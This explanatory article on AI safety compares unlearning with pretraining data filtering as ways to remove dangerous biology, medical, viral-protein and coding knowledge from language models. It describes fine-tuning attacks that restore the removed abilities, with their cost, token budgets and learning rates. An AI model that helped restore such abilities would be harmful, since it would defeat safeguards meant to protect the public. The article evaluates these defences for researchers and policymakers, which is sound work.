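If an attacker supplies the answers to 628 questions from a set the size of Deeb and Roger's, which has 785 four-option questions, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 85%. But the model has learned only what the attacker already knew, and it still scores 25% on the other 157 questions. Supplying ten facts would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

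The formula doesn't apply if unlearning has only hidden the facts, as it did with Deeb and Roger's dates. Hidden facts are much more useful than removed ones to someone planning to misuse the model, because training it on facts they already know can make it output others they don't.

Maiwald and colleagues found something similar to this split between rules and facts in models that predict missing parts of proteins. They trained some models without viral proteins and others without particular groups of them. Leaving out a group mainly made the model worse at predicting proteins in that group, and a model predicted a virus family's proteins well only if it had been trained on proteins from that family.

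A more general skill did transfer. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict how mutations affect a protein, using measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the gap to an unfiltered model without this fine-tuning. Giving the unfiltered model the same fine-tuning widened the gap again. Training on non-viral proteins improved the shared skill but apparently could not replace what the unfiltered model had learned from viruses. Protein families contain shared patterns as well as isolated details, so this result is only an analogy for isolated facts such as dates and capital cities.

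### Someone who lacks the facts but can find examples

It matters which part a would-be attacker can supply themselves. For example, an attacker who wants help writing malicious software can use public code to retrain the model to program, and they don't have to be a good programmer to download that code. This would be true even if the skill had been deleted perfectly, although the attacker would then need more examples and computer time.

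Suppose an attacker wants a particular unpublished detail of a laboratory procedure. If the model never learned it, fine-tuning on related papers can't supply it unless the model can infer it from them. Otherwise, the attacker would have to find the detail before training the model on it, and would then no longer need the model to recall it.

Real tasks usually require both skills and facts. A person who has found the relevant documents may still want help understanding them, and removing facts from a model does little to stop it from giving that help. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biology papers. When they put each paper's abstract in the prompt, models that had never trained on such material answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

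O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could also find and read the documents, so the model may add little. This argument is most convincing for simple questions whose answers are in an abstract, and less so for tasks that involve combining many papers, where the model's general reading and reasoning skills could save a novice a lot of work.

### Filtering before training

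Leaving the material out of pretraining should protect facts better than unlearning does, because retraining on other facts can't reveal what the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

The researchers first compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8 to 9% of documents. A second version, used in the last stage of training, passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

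The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. They report that the models were substantially resistant, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of models' training data, then measured how much fine-tuning the models needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did. They tested removing whole documents and replacing each medical token with a blank marker. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after the unlearning method RMU, and 13 times as many after token replacement.

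Maiwald and colleagues' results for proteins are the least favourable to filtering. Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored almost all the lost performance and cost under $80 for the largest model.

| | Biological threats | Medicine | Viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 1.8 billion | 3 billion |
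| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | About 36 billion (estimated) | 315 billion |
| Fine-tuning | 305 million tokens | Until parity | Up to 1.3 billion tokens |
| Measure | Accuracy on questions | Loss on medical articles | Loss on viral proteins, and mutation predictions |
| Outcome | Substantial resistance | Parity, later than after RMU | Almost full recovery |

### Reconciling the filtering results

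O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering whole documents had more than a tenfold advantage over later removal. Rathi and Radford also filtered whole documents but found only a 1.5-fold advantage. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

One difference between the studies is the domain they filtered. Medical terms are common on the web, and Rathi and Radford's classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, while their document filter removed only 18%. The filtered models must therefore have been trained on a good deal of medical text. O'Brien and colleagues chose a narrower subject and deliberately removed more text than necessary, so their models probably had less relevant knowledge before fine-tuning.

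The measures also differ. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their shared vocabulary and style, which return quickly. Answering a question about a particular virus usually requires knowing a particular fact. On this view, the medical test was closer to testing a skill and the biology test closer to testing facts, so the medical result is weaker evidence of how well filtering protects individual facts.

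Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP, close to the 50% they had set as the target for their unfiltered model. They therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer when the alternatives weren't shown. These precautions make the resistance more credible.

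The size of the attack matters most. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, which is a lot compared with earlier attacks on unlearning but only 0.055% of their models' pretraining data. Rathi and Radford used the common ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, so their largest model would have been pretrained on about 36 billion tokens. The same 305 million tokens would be about 0.8% of that model's pretraining data, a share 15 times as large as in O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

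Rathi and Radford searched for the learning rate that restored medical capability in the fewest steps, and settled on 0.0005 for their largest model. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate, 0.00002. Larger models often need lower rates, so this doesn't prove that their attack was too weak, but a search might have found a rate that worked faster.

Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305 million tokens as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost biology knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount their models resisted. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the $50 estimate is a lower limit. Even $500 would be affordable for many people, so the protection would depend mainly on how hard the documents are to find.

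It is also unclear whether the effects of filtering are harder to undo with fine-tuning in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share, because filtering had reduced their performance more. In the latter tests, the cost of recovery rose from under $2 for a model with 150 million weights to between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they trained only one model of each kind at each size.

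The case for filtering is weaker for skills because an attacker can easily find new examples, and Marosi and Antal's filtered model needed little new Rust code to close half of its gap.

### The case for removal as a delay

Removal doesn't have to be permanent to be worthwhile if it stops people who lack the money, patience or knowledge to undo it. Many people who download a model never fine-tune it, so a removed ability stays removed for them. If a determined attacker needs a few extra weeks, others can use that time to repair vulnerable software or prepare in other ways.

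Filtering supports this case better than unlearning does. It requires few extra resources, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't regain the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Developers can also add circuit breaking, which made the filtered models more resistant to example questions in the prompt and to direct tampering with their activations.

However, a developer has to decide on filtering early. Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. A developer with a finished model has only the weaker methods, or a method like UNDO, which still needs a substantial share of the compute of retraining.

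How long removal delays attackers also depends on what the developer removes. The delay could be long if attackers would struggle to find the removed facts. If the training examples are public and fine-tuning costs $50, the delay may last only until one competent person decides to do the work. Once that person publishes the fine-tuned model, others can use it without any data or expertise.

### The case that it gives false assurance

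Before any fine-tuning, an unlearned model can look safer than a filtered one. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the unlearning method RMU made the model's loss on medical text about three times as high as filtering by replacing medical tokens did. A few steps of fine-tuning removed most of that difference, so a developer or regulator who ranked the two methods by their scores at release would have chosen the less durable one.

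If a developer would publish the weights anyway, removing dangerous knowledge adds some protection, provided that it doesn't replace a better safeguard. But if the developer publishes them only because the model now scores at chance on a test of that knowledge, removal has increased the risk, since an attacker can obtain the model and restore what was removed.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how developers decide whether to release a model, which relearning experiments can't settle. The experiments do show that a score at release can't justify the claim that a skill is gone. A developer who makes that claim should at least report a relearning curve, with the strongest result from several learning rates and a suitable baseline. The curve should continue well past the point where the safeguard first appears to hold, because the hardened QwQ model looked safe at ten pairs and had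 failed by 25.

If anyone can teach the model a skill from public examples, the fact that it returns slowly is weak grounds for release. The developer should assume that someone will restore the skill and ask whether the model would still be acceptable. For facts that are hard to find, filtering the training data gives a better reason for confidence, provided that the fine-tuning attack used to test it includes related documents and the test questions cover facts that those documents don't contain.

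### What developers have done

Many developers already filter some pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as open-weight examples. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

Evo 2, a DNA model described in *Nature* in 2026, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability they restored.

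Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, kept their model weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code private. They argue that filtering alone is not enough, and that developers and governments may also need to control access to the models or the most dangerous data. Controlling the data is consistent with their finding that a model needs examples from a virus family to perform well on that family, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

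Rathi and Radford suggest that companies that keep their weights private could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They could make the second by training the filtered model on the missing material instead of starting again. An open-weight developer could also publish a filtered model, but anyone with enough of the missing material could then do the same training.
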